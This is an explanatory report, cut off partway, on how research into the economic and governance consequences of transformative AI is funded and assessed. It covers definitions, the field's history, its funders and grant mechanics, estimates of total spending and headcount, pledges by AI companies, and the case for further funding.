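# Funding and impact assessment of research on the economic and governance consequences of transformative AI

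## What the research studies, who does it and how it is paid for

Since about the mid-2010s, a small number of economists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers have studied what very capable artificial intelligence would do to incomes, governments and the distribution of power, and how societies could prepare for it. The field has no settled name. For most of that time it has depended on universities, a few foundations and some wealthy donors. More recently, AI companies have built their own research teams, and in 2026 the British government did the same. Funders disagree about how much more money the work deserves and how anyone could tell whether a particular institute has made a difference.

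### Transformative AI and three kinds of question

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in 2016. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research agenda for economists by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, adopts the idea and adds the condition that the change happens much faster than in past revolutions. The term is defined by AI's effects, whereas the more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system well short of human ability in some respects could still transform an economy, and AGI might change less than its makers expect if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts.

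Economists want a threshold they can measure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the same three economists later defined transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, to at least three to five times its historical rate. In the United States, total factor productivity has grown by very roughly 1% a year in recent decades, which would put the threshold at around 3 to 5%. In their earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also noted a much stricter test, real output growing by 30% a year. An economist who models 4% productivity growth is studying transformative AI by the first test but not by the second, so estimates of the field's size depend partly on which test is used.

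Research on the economics, governance, law and strategy of AI is called non-technical research to distinguish it from technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and tests whether they do. The name is slightly misleading, since much of the economics is heavily mathematical.

Economists in this field typically ask who would earn income if AI could do most work. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, reasons from scarcity. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input, and labour was cheap because population grew to the limit that the land could feed. Factories and machines then made capital easy to multiply, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots can stand in for people, labour becomes as easy to multiply as machines and loses its special value. In simulations that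 Korinek ran with the economist Donghyun Suh, output grows more than tenfold in twenty years in the transformative scenarios, while total wages first rise and then fall almost to nothing. Somebody would own that output, and the practical problem is how households would get a share of it without wages and how governments would raise money without taxing wages.

Other economists doubt that the change would come so fast. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by Ben Jones on bottlenecks: even with unlimited machine intelligence, laboratory experiments and regulators take time, and people are slow to adopt new things.

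Governance research concerns rules and who enforces them. One question is who may block a dangerous training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. For the most part, the company that controls the computers decides whether to start a run. A researcher who wants to give someone else a veto has to say which body would hold it, what evidence would justify using it, how that body would learn about the run, and what would stop the company from moving the work abroad. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own research institute, it raised the related questions of who should know if AI systems begin to improve themselves and how to govern such systems.

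Macrostrategy researchers try to work out which large problems advanced AI will raise and which to work on first. A donor with a fixed budget, for example, might have to choose between preparing for mass unemployment, preventing a coup by whoever controls an automated army, and working out what rights digital minds should have. A macrostrategy researcher would try to determine which of these is most serious, which can wait, and whether the list is missing anything. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the work as usually several steps from anything a policymaker could act on. Macrostrategy researchers spend less time in policy circles than governance researchers, and have less say over the technology than safety researchers inside AI companies. The charity guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research.

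These kinds of work overlap. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have modelled whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. Agrawal and colleagues observe that if it could, the central question becomes who controls the AI, which is a question about governance.

### How the field grew

*One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) recounts that the economist Anton Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI. The subject got its first big meeting two years later, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation whose working papers circulate widely among economists, held a conference in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb as organisers and opens with a paper on how AI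 would affect innovation. The book that followed in 2019 dealt mainly with narrow systems, which do one task well. An exception comes at the end, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the economists that he saw little that people do that computers would not eventually do too.

In March 2024, a workshop at Asilomar, California, discussed the more radical possibility. The discussions fed into a draft agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab paid for. The finished version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), names nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and human well-being.

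The same three people organised the conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025 that NBER (2025) lists as its workshop on the economics of transformative AI. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Brynjolfsson opened it by telling the authors to suspend disbelief, assume that the technology already existed, and work out what followed for their own specialism. He took his description of the technology from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who pictured millions of systems at the level of the world's best minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. An economist in 2017 could still spend a paper asking whether AI would matter much, but the 2025 authors had to assume it would, which let them get further into wages, taxes and market power. But their conclusions are only as useful as the assumption is likely, and the editors claim no more than that its probability is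 above zero.

The University of Chicago Press published the meeting's sixteen studies in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). NBER rules forbid policy recommendations, so the chapters on tax and safety spending offer only frameworks. Tracing a law back to the book will therefore require finding the people who turned a framework into a proposal.

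By the summer of 2026 the topic had become central to economics. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a short statement, "We Must Act Now", which Korinek helped organise.

Much of the early work on macrostrategy came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, and from the Global Priorities Institute. Both have since shut down, as 80,000 Hours notes, and small nonprofits now do much of their work.

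### Who does the research

Korinek has worked in or with most of the types of organisation that do this research. He is a professor at the University of Virginia, where he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative in 2025 with Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. The university's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* describes it as the first research centre dedicated to the subject, with support from the university's College of Arts & Sciences. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, has a wider remit. In December 2025 it presented a collection of essays on transformative AI, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), to an audience that included investors and policymakers. The lab's funding comes from industry, government and nonprofit sources, according to a disclosure published by the NBER.

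Independent institutes have no tuition income and depend mostly on grants. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Korinek has also been affiliated, works on the governance questions. Epoch AI collects data on the technology, and other researchers build on its figures. Korinek, for instance, multiplies the fourfold annual growth in the computing power behind leading models by Epoch's estimate that algorithms improve two and a half times a year, which gives a tenfold annual rise in effective computing power. Forethought, which began in mid-2024, works on macrostrategy. In its founding announcement, Forethought said it meant to stay small and write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, leaving direct work with policymakers to others.

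AI companies employ researchers too. The Anthropic Institute combines three of the company's existing teams, which test the limits of its models, study how people use them, and track their effect on jobs. Korinek joined it on leave from the University of Virginia. One result is the working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is also on leave from a university, Duke, according to *AI poaching*, Jewish World Review's reprint of a Washington Post report. These teams can see data that nobody outside their company has, but their employer has a stake in the findings.

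Governments entered this field most recently. In June 2026 the UK government (2026) announced the AI Economics Institute, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter from a nonprofit that works on AI and the economy, reports that more than thirty firms have agreed to give the institute data on how they use AI at work. The institute will fund outside research as well as doing its own. Most of its stated topics, such as adoption by firms and effects on particular occupations, concern current AI, so how much of its budget counts as research on transformative AI is a matter of judgement.

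The researchers in this field are hard to count because some work on it only part of the time. A professor may spend one day a week on it, and a company economist may write about current software one month and about AGI the next. People who estimate the field's size therefore use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. Two professors who each spend half their week on it count as one FTE.

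### How a grant works

A grant usually starts with a proposal that sets out the work, the people and the cost. The funder's staff assess it, sometimes with outside reviewers. If the funder approves it, the two sides sign an agreement. The funder then pays in a lump sum or in instalments, often with a progress report due before the next payment.

General support goes to an organisation as a whole, which can spend it on salaries, rent or research that nobody had planned when the donor gave the money. Forethought started with this kind of support from two rich donors, who had funded it until about March 2026. It was looking for another $1–2 million to hire more easily, depend less on those two donors and have two years of funding in hand. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work and has to be spent on that work. The 2025 Stanford conference, for example, was funded by Microsoft and a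 numbered grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Project grants make it easier to see what the money bought. General support suits research whose questions change from month to month, as they do in AI, but the donor has to trust the people doing it.

A commitment is money a funder has promised, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. If a foundation awards an institute $900,000 in equal yearly installments over three years, a tally of commitments records $900,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a tally of disbursements records $300,000 each year. The difference averages out across small grants but not large pledges. Windfall Trust reports that Anthropic has pledged $350 million for research and reskilling, but that figure alone doesn't show how much reached researchers in 2026 or how much will go to training workers instead.

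A foundation such as Sloan gives away its own funds, and its board and staff choose the recipients. A donor adviser such as Longview Philanthropy finds and vets projects, then recommends them to wealthy donors, who keep the final say over their money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is somewhere in between, because it runs large grant programmes much as a foundation would, but most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A grant that both a donor and an adviser report can be counted twice by mistake.

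A company programme distributes the firm's own resources, which may not be cash. Under its Economic Futures Program, Anthropic called for research proposals, invited the successful applicants to symposia in Washington and London, and offered research institutions API credits, which are prepaid use of its models. Credits are very useful to an economist who needs to run a model on a million documents, but they can't be used to pay a research assistant.

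### What one paper can change

Suppose a foundation pays an economist $200,000 to study unemployment insurance. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. She finds that office workers who lose their jobs to AI need about a year to retrain, and proposes extending benefits when job losses in an occupation pass a set level. Her paper is the grant's output. If a state legislature adopts the rule, that is an outcome, a change in what other people do because of the paper. The impact comes later, when laid-off bookkeepers keep their homes while they retrain. The foundation presumably had a chain like this in mind when it made the grant, and a written version of the chain is called a theory of change.

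The counterfactual is what would have happened without the paper. Perhaps a second economist was working on the same idea and would have persuaded the legislature one year later. If 10,000 workers a year draw the longer benefits, the rule has helped 100,000 people after ten years, but the paper made a difference only to the 10,000 in the first year.

A trade union may also have campaigned for the law, and a recession may have frightened legislators into voting for it. Attribution means crediting the law to a single cause, which would be hard to defend here. Contribution is the weaker claim that the paper was one of several causes, and a bill that copied the economist's formula would be decent evidence for it. A randomised trial, which assigns people or places by chance to receive something or not, could settle a different question. The state could lengthen benefits in some counties, picked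 by lot, and compare them with the rest. This would show how longer benefits affect workers, but not whether the paper changed the law.

Now suppose that the paper succeeds and nine others follow on the same question. The first was worth $10 million to the public, and each of the others, which only refine the estimate, is worth $100,000. The average value is $1.09 million a paper, more than five times the $200,000 that each one costs. The marginal value, the good that the next paper would do, is about $100,000, or half its cost. Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation or a field could spend well. This field has none left for research on the length of unemployment benefits, however good its record, but it may have plenty for a question that nobody has studied yet.

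## How much money the research receives

Funders need to know how much money the research already receives to judge what another grant would add, but no official total exists. Some funders count promises and others count awards, and most combine this research with other work on AI. The best anyone can do is estimate the total separately from grants and from staff, then compare the results. For 2025, the estimate from grants is between $80 million and $165 million, and the estimate from staff is roughly $40 million to $70 million. About $100 million seems a fair guess, though it could easily be off by half. In 2026, AI companies and a foundation linked to one of them promised several times that amount, but a good part of the money is for things other than research, and little of it seems to have reached researchers yet.

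### Counting the grants

Much of the philanthropic money for governance and macrostrategy research comes from funders who describe their field as AI safety, a label that covers both technical and non-technical work. According to a tally of these funders compiled in August 2026, Coefficient Giving gave by far the most in 2025, about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy directed a little over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million. Three smaller funds gave about $19 million combined, bringing the total to roughly $550 million.

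Some of these numbers are rough. One small fund's $10 million is a yearly average of the $30 million it has raised in three years. The Coefficient figure is the total of the published grants from two programmes. It includes some money that has little to do with AI, because one of the programmes covers global catastrophic risks in general, and it omits any grants that Coefficient hasn't published.

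Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation's spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from $400 million to exclude technical safety research leaves $243 million.

That remainder is an upper limit on funding for non-technical research, because it includes everything other than technical safety, such as training courses, conferences, campaigns, journalism and lobbying. In 2019, for example, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student summer programme that became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people for careers in AI safety. Grants like this don't directly pay for either technical or non-technical research.

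Even the ceiling is uncertain. Coefficient counts more than 200 grants within its $157 million, while the tally includes only 226 published grants for all of Coefficient's AI work that year. If the two counts cover the same grants, about 25 grants account for the remaining $243 million, at nearly $10 million each. That is possible, since general support for a large organisation can reach $10 million or more. It seems more likely that some of the technical grants were never in the public database, in which case subtracting the full $157 million removes too much.

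The other funders' totals need similar adjustments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to 89 organisations, and about $29 million of it went to groups working on AI ($28 million to $31 million, depending on how one counts groups that work on several problems). Schmidt Sciences' $10 million paid for a technical programme, so it does not count towards the non-technical total. If the rest divided their money as Coefficient did, with about 39% going to technical work, they add about $84 million to that total. The upper limit for all the safety funders together is then about $330 million.

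Grant databases list the recipient and the amount, but they don't show how much of that money paid for research, because an institute that receives general support may employ both researchers and people who brief politicians. If a quarter of the money paid for research, the research total was about $80 million, and if half did, it was about $165 million. A share much above half is hard to believe, given everything else the money has to cover.

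### Counting the people

The second method estimates spending from the number of staff and what they cost. The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, is 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many people at each one worked on the subject.

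Some of the 489 people are not researchers who depend on grants. The total includes 85 who work for government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and 79 who work at groups listed as advocates. Excluding them leaves 325. Another 20 work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 15 for Coefficient itself, and six for a whistleblower charity and a watchdog. Excluding these as well leaves 284. Another analyst would classify some groups differently. The AI Futures Project, for instance, is listed as an advocate but is best known for its forecasts.

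The cost of employing a researcher includes payroll taxes, an office, computing, travel and administrators as well as salary. If the total is between $150,000 and $250,000 a year, with British universities towards the bottom of that range and San Francisco nonprofits at or above the top, 284 people cost between $43 million and $71 million a year. At $200,000 each, GovAI's 40 people would need $8 million a year, Epoch AI's 20 would need $4 million, and Forethought's eight would need $1.6 million. These are estimates of what the institutes spend, and what they received from donors in a particular year could be quite different.

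Some people who work in the field have objected that the headcount is too high, and others that it is too low. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned transformative AI, and suspected the same of other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the people listed at these two institutes removes about 30 people and reduces the low estimate to $38 million.

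A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical laboratory, thought the undercounting was worse. In his view, the list covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work under another name. He also said Chinese groups were missing. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were absent. The compiler accepted most of these criticisms and agreed that the figure was a proxy.

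Economics is the biggest gap for this subject. Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, Korinek's initiative at Virginia and Anthropic, which has in-house economists, all lack entries of their own. The grant count also excludes most of these people, since universities pay professors' salaries and few economists apply to AI safety funders. If economists and unlisted academics brought the true number to 500 people, the cost at $200,000 each would be $100 million.

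The two methods can also cover different periods. A grant total for 2025 can include the full value of a three-year grant, while a headcount counts only one year of salaries. That alone could explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

The field has grown since 2022, but probably by less than the fivefold rise in non-technical staff between the same compiler's estimate of about 100 that year and the count of 489 three years later. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same period. But organisations founded by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 489 staff, probably because those organisations grew a great deal and the earlier count missed many of their people.

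### What AI companies have promised

Both estimates cover 2025, before the largest funding commitments were made. The largest one focused on economics came in May 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million, according to Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. The money is for better measurement and forecasting of AI's economic effects, help for workers and communities during the disruption, and new ways of sharing income if wages matter less. Only the first purpose is clearly research, though the third combines studies with trials of new institutions. The foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money, and it expected to announce its first projects later in 2026.

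The foundation is new to giving on this scale. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for community groups, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the next year for health, jobs, children's mental health and other causes. The $250 million is probably part of that $1 billion, so adding the two would likely count it twice.

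By the autumn the foundation was making large awards, but mostly for other purposes. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and newsrooms. Later that month the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. In September the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programmes, in health, AI resilience and civil society, and its latest news included no economic award. The foundation may not have dropped its plan, but it had not yet carried it out.

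Anthropic's main pledge is more clearly for research. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company promised $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million for a national fellowship for people early in their careers. Together these make up the $350 million that Windfall Trust described as money for research and reskilling. The fellowship pays its members to help nonprofits use AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 host organisations would each get a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. Because the fellowship does not fund research, the relevant figure is $200 million.

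Anthropic set out the grant rules in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and proposals below $1 million won't qualify. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't. At the usual grant sizes, $200 million would pay for about seven to forty projects, mostly large trials and pilots of economic policies.

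This is a sharp change from 2025, when Anthropic offered awards of up to $50,000. The company found many small grants hard to manage. An economist who needs $200,000 for a study of unemployment insurance, as in the earlier example, now needs too little to be funded unless a larger institution includes her study in its own proposal. A big increase in total funding may therefore do little for professors working alone or institutes with three people.

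The smaller company grants suit such people better, though they don't add up to much. Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists eight scholars who each receive $100,000 to spend as they like, or $800,000 in total, plus computing resources. OpenAI, the company rather than the foundation, chose 14 think-tank projects in August 2026. They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, according to Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. That is about $71,000 in cash per project, perhaps enough for one junior researcher for part of a year. OpenAI also has an Economic Research Exchange, where its own economists support outside researchers' projects. This support has some value, but it is hard to measure in dollars.

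The 2025 Stanford conference, which Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation helped fund, almost certainly cost too little to change any of these totals noticeably.

### Foundations and governments outside AI safety

The largest pledge from traditional philanthropy comes from Humanity AI, a joint programme of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. They have pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. That would double the field's annual funding if it all went to research on transformative AI, but the programme covers education, the arts, work and security, and little of the money appears to be for research. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for projects led by communities, such as groups of workers, artists or students who want a say in how AI is used.

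Schmidt Sciences funds research on the economy through its AI at Work programme. The 2026 round offers economists and other social scientists up to $200,000 each. The programme lists 18 projects for 2025, which would have cost $3.6 million if each had received the 2026 maximum. Marine Technology News reported that the reviewers included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and that winners also get help with computing. The projects study today's tools. One tests AI support for pharmacies in Kenya, and another examines whether AI assistants make manual workers more productive.

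Government money is harder to trace because it sits inside general research budgets. The University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) is a typical announcement of nearly €7.5 million from the European Research Council for four projects at the university. Only one concerns AI and authoritarian rule, while the others study political trust, Antarctic ice and ancient plankton. If the four got similar sums, the AI project received a little under €1.9 million. Someone would have to read thousands of such announcements to add up what governments spend, and nobody seems to have done it. Funding for the British government's AI Economics Institute will be easier to count because it is a single body, but most of its topics concern current AI.

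The table below compares the main amounts. "Awarded" means that the funder has chosen the recipients, though some may not have received all the money yet.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose | Promised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | About $400M, less $157M for technical safety | AI safety of all kinds | Awarded |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | Just over $60M | AI safety of all kinds | Awarded, mostly by its donors |
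| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $29M of $34M | Groups working on AI | Awarded |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI at Work | 2025 | Perhaps $3.6M | Effects of current AI tools on work | Awarded |
| Humanity AI | Five years | $500M | Education, work, arts, security | Promised; first grants under way |
| Google | First cohort | $0.8M | Eight scholars of AI and the economy | Awarded |
| OpenAI (the company) | 2026 | $1M, plus up to $1M in credits | 14 think-tank projects | Awarded |
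| European Research Council | 2026 | Just under €1.9M | One project on AI authoritarianism | Awarded |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | 2026 | $250M to begin with | Measurement, worker support, income sharing | Promised |
| Anthropic, research fund | 2026 | $200M | Trials and pilots of economic policies | Promised |
| Anthropic, fellowship | 2026 | $150M | Placing fellows in nonprofits | Promised |

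### How definitions move the total

The four largest pledges in this table for AI and society total $1.1 billion. They come from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic (which made two) and Humanity AI. The total could be described, roughly accurately, as new money for dealing with AI's economic effects.

Most of this money is not for research. Without the fellowship and Humanity AI, the total is $450 million. If the OpenAI Foundation divided its $250 million equally among its three purposes, about $83 million would go to measurement and forecasting, and the total would fall to about $283 million.

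Large pilots also make it harder to say how much money goes to research. Suppose Anthropic's fund pays for a trial that gives 1,000 displaced workers $1,000 a month for two years. The payments come to $24 million, and the economists who design the trial and analyse the results might cost another $3 million. Accountants would probably count the full $27 million as research spending, as they do with drugs in a medical trial, but it wouldn't employ more economists than a $3 million grant would. If half of Anthropic's fund goes to participants in this way, about $180 million is left for the research itself.

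The money would also arrive over several years. Neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation published a payment schedule with its announcement. If spread over four years, the $450 million would add about $112 million a year, about as much as the whole field had in 2025. The narrower $180 million would add $45 million a year, which would still be a large change for a field this size.

The funding total also depends on which AI the research is about. Economists can learn about adoption and retraining from a study of how a current chatbot affects call-centre staff, and some of those findings may still hold when AI can do most jobs, but the study won't help them work out how to tax an economy without wages. A strict definition would exclude all 18 of Schmidt Sciences' projects and most of Google's. It would include a trial of long-term income support for people who may never work again, which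 Anthropic's fund would consider, because such a trial only makes sense if the change is drastic. Broad definitions suit critics who think the field has plenty of money, and narrow ones suit institutes that are raising funds, so it helps to check which definition a figure uses before relying on it.

Double counting is a smaller problem. It can happen because funders often give to other funders. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker, expects to distribute about $20 million in 2026. Its first donors include Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund; Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife provides most of Coefficient's money; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has its own line in the tally. If any of these donors also reports the gift to Lightcone Commons, the tally counts the same dollars twice. Such overlaps make little difference to a total of $550 million,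 but they could matter more for non-technical research, where $5 million counted twice would be 5% of the estimate.

### How much larger 2026 will be

The August tally also includes forecasts for 2026, in which the total would rise from about $550 million to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient's AI giving would account for about half of that increase, rising from $400 million to $1 billion, and Longview's would rise from $60 million to $350 million.

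Coefficient Giving's own chief executive, Alexander Berger, was much more cautious. In his March 2026 letter, he warned that the organisation might not increase its AI spending dramatically that year because staff time was limited. Grantmakers can move money quickly by renewing and enlarging grants to organisations they already know, or they can help found new organisations, which takes months of work and uses very little money at first. Berger hoped for growth in 2026 but preferred helping to found new organisations if that would let Coefficient Giving give much more in 2027 and 2028.

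A billion dollars for AI would roughly match what Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025. Its total giving rose by more than 50% that year, to a record high, but its AI giving would have to rise by 150% in 2026 to reach that amount. However, the forecast is five months newer than the letter, Berger was saying publicly by late July that Coefficient might grow a lot, and nearly all its programmes started the year with bigger budgets. A figure between $500 million and $800 million seems more likely than either extreme, but this is little better than a guess. If technical work kept its 2025 share, the non-technical remainder would be about $240 million with no growth and about $610 million if the forecast came true. No other funder's plans affect the range as much.

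The Longview forecast is a simple extrapolation from the running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for a full year. One or two very large gifts in the spring could have produced the increase, and they may not recur.

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $250 million for economic futures. The forecast for the foundation is also $250 million, but it is a guess about different spending, on AI safety and resilience. Nobody has published a forecast of how much economic research the foundation will pay for in 2026.

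All these amounts are small beside the fortunes created when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company matches its employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own. Before the listing, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts shown to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense related to charitable giving.

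In October, Anthropic itself also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, provided that stockholders agreed (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard gives for the listing, 5% is worth about $75 billion. Anthropic named AI's effects on workers as one example of what the fund might address, but it had in mind bolder measures than research, such as direct payments to particular groups of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed who would run the fund or receive its money.

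A tenth of one percent of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than the best guess for the whole field's funding in 2025. No one knows whether even that much will go to research on transformative AI. The charities that Pollard interviewed work on extreme poverty and wild animals, and the first gift by a co-founder to become public after the listing was for a children's savings scheme run by the American government. Donors also need people to find and check projects, and Berger described a shortage of such people at Coefficient. The value of the pledges changes with the share price.

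Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the 2026 totals will include very little of this money.

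## The case for spending more

People who want more money for this research usually make four claims: that very capable AI could change the economy enormously, perhaps within ten years; that governments and companies are already making choices that depend on unanswered questions; that few people are working on those questions; and that more money would produce more good research on them. All four must be true to justify more funding. For example, if AI is about to transform the economy but every suitable researcher already has a job, extra money would mostly raise salaries.

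### How much could change, and how soon

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will do better than people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. He argues that this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should therefore treat it as urgently as they would a world war or a pandemic.

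In *Economists, mobilize*, his colleague Joel Becker quotes this argument and asks how many economists would disagree with it. Becker adds that AI companies are openly trying to replace human thinking, and that no trend he knows of shows progress slowing. Talking to economists about AI reminds him of March 2020, when he flew home to London in a mask and gloves and his family laughed at him. But people also laugh at those who prepare for disasters that never happen, so the argument depends on the probabilities.

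Other economists' forecasts support Cunningham's probability more than his shock. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 leading economists conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year, as it did in the decade to 2001. Respondents thought firms would adopt AI slowly, power plants and data centres would take years to build, and ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains.

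This is a serious objection, because these economists accept that the technology could arrive soon and still don't expect it to transform growth. But in the rapid scenario, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth.

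The survey respondents were also very unsure, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1% to 7% a year. An economy that grows by 1% a year for 25 years ends up 28% larger, while one that grows by 7% ends up more than five times as large, and a finance ministry can't make one plan for both. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the same people might well give the rapid scenario a higher probability now.

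Some funders have already changed their minds about the pace of AI progress. In his March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that he had started each of the past few years half expecting a slowdown, and that people who thought AGI was close had predicted better than he had. He also acknowledged that this sort of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

Cunningham helped Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek organise the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now". They and the other signatories warn that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In the press release for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Two days later, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists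 issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

Andrew McAfee, who has worked on the subject with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, refused to sign the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, and objects to building new institutions before anyone knows what the effects will be. But he wrote his own version, which kept the demand that economists act now to understand transformative AI. He and the organisers both want the research, though they disagree about how fast AI will change the economy and how much governments should do in advance.

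### Choices that depend on missing answers

A state legislature that wants to extend unemployment benefits for people in occupations exposed to AI first has to know which occupations those are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of what people do with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and the AI skills that employers ask for in job postings. The measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom such a law would presumably be meant to help. The legislature's choice of measure would therefore affect which workers received the extended benefits.

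Anthropic lists more gaps in the agenda for its $200 million research fund. Evidence on retraining is mixed and may not apply to disruption by AI. Economists don't know who would ultimately bear a tax on AI's returns, or how much each design would raise. American support for displaced workers is designed for people who will soon find another job, and few people have tested ways to help those who won't. Retraining was nevertheless the most popular of six policies in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where 72% of the economists supported it. The economists expected it to bring about 2.8 million people into the labour force if AI advanced rapidly, a forecast that a trial could help test.

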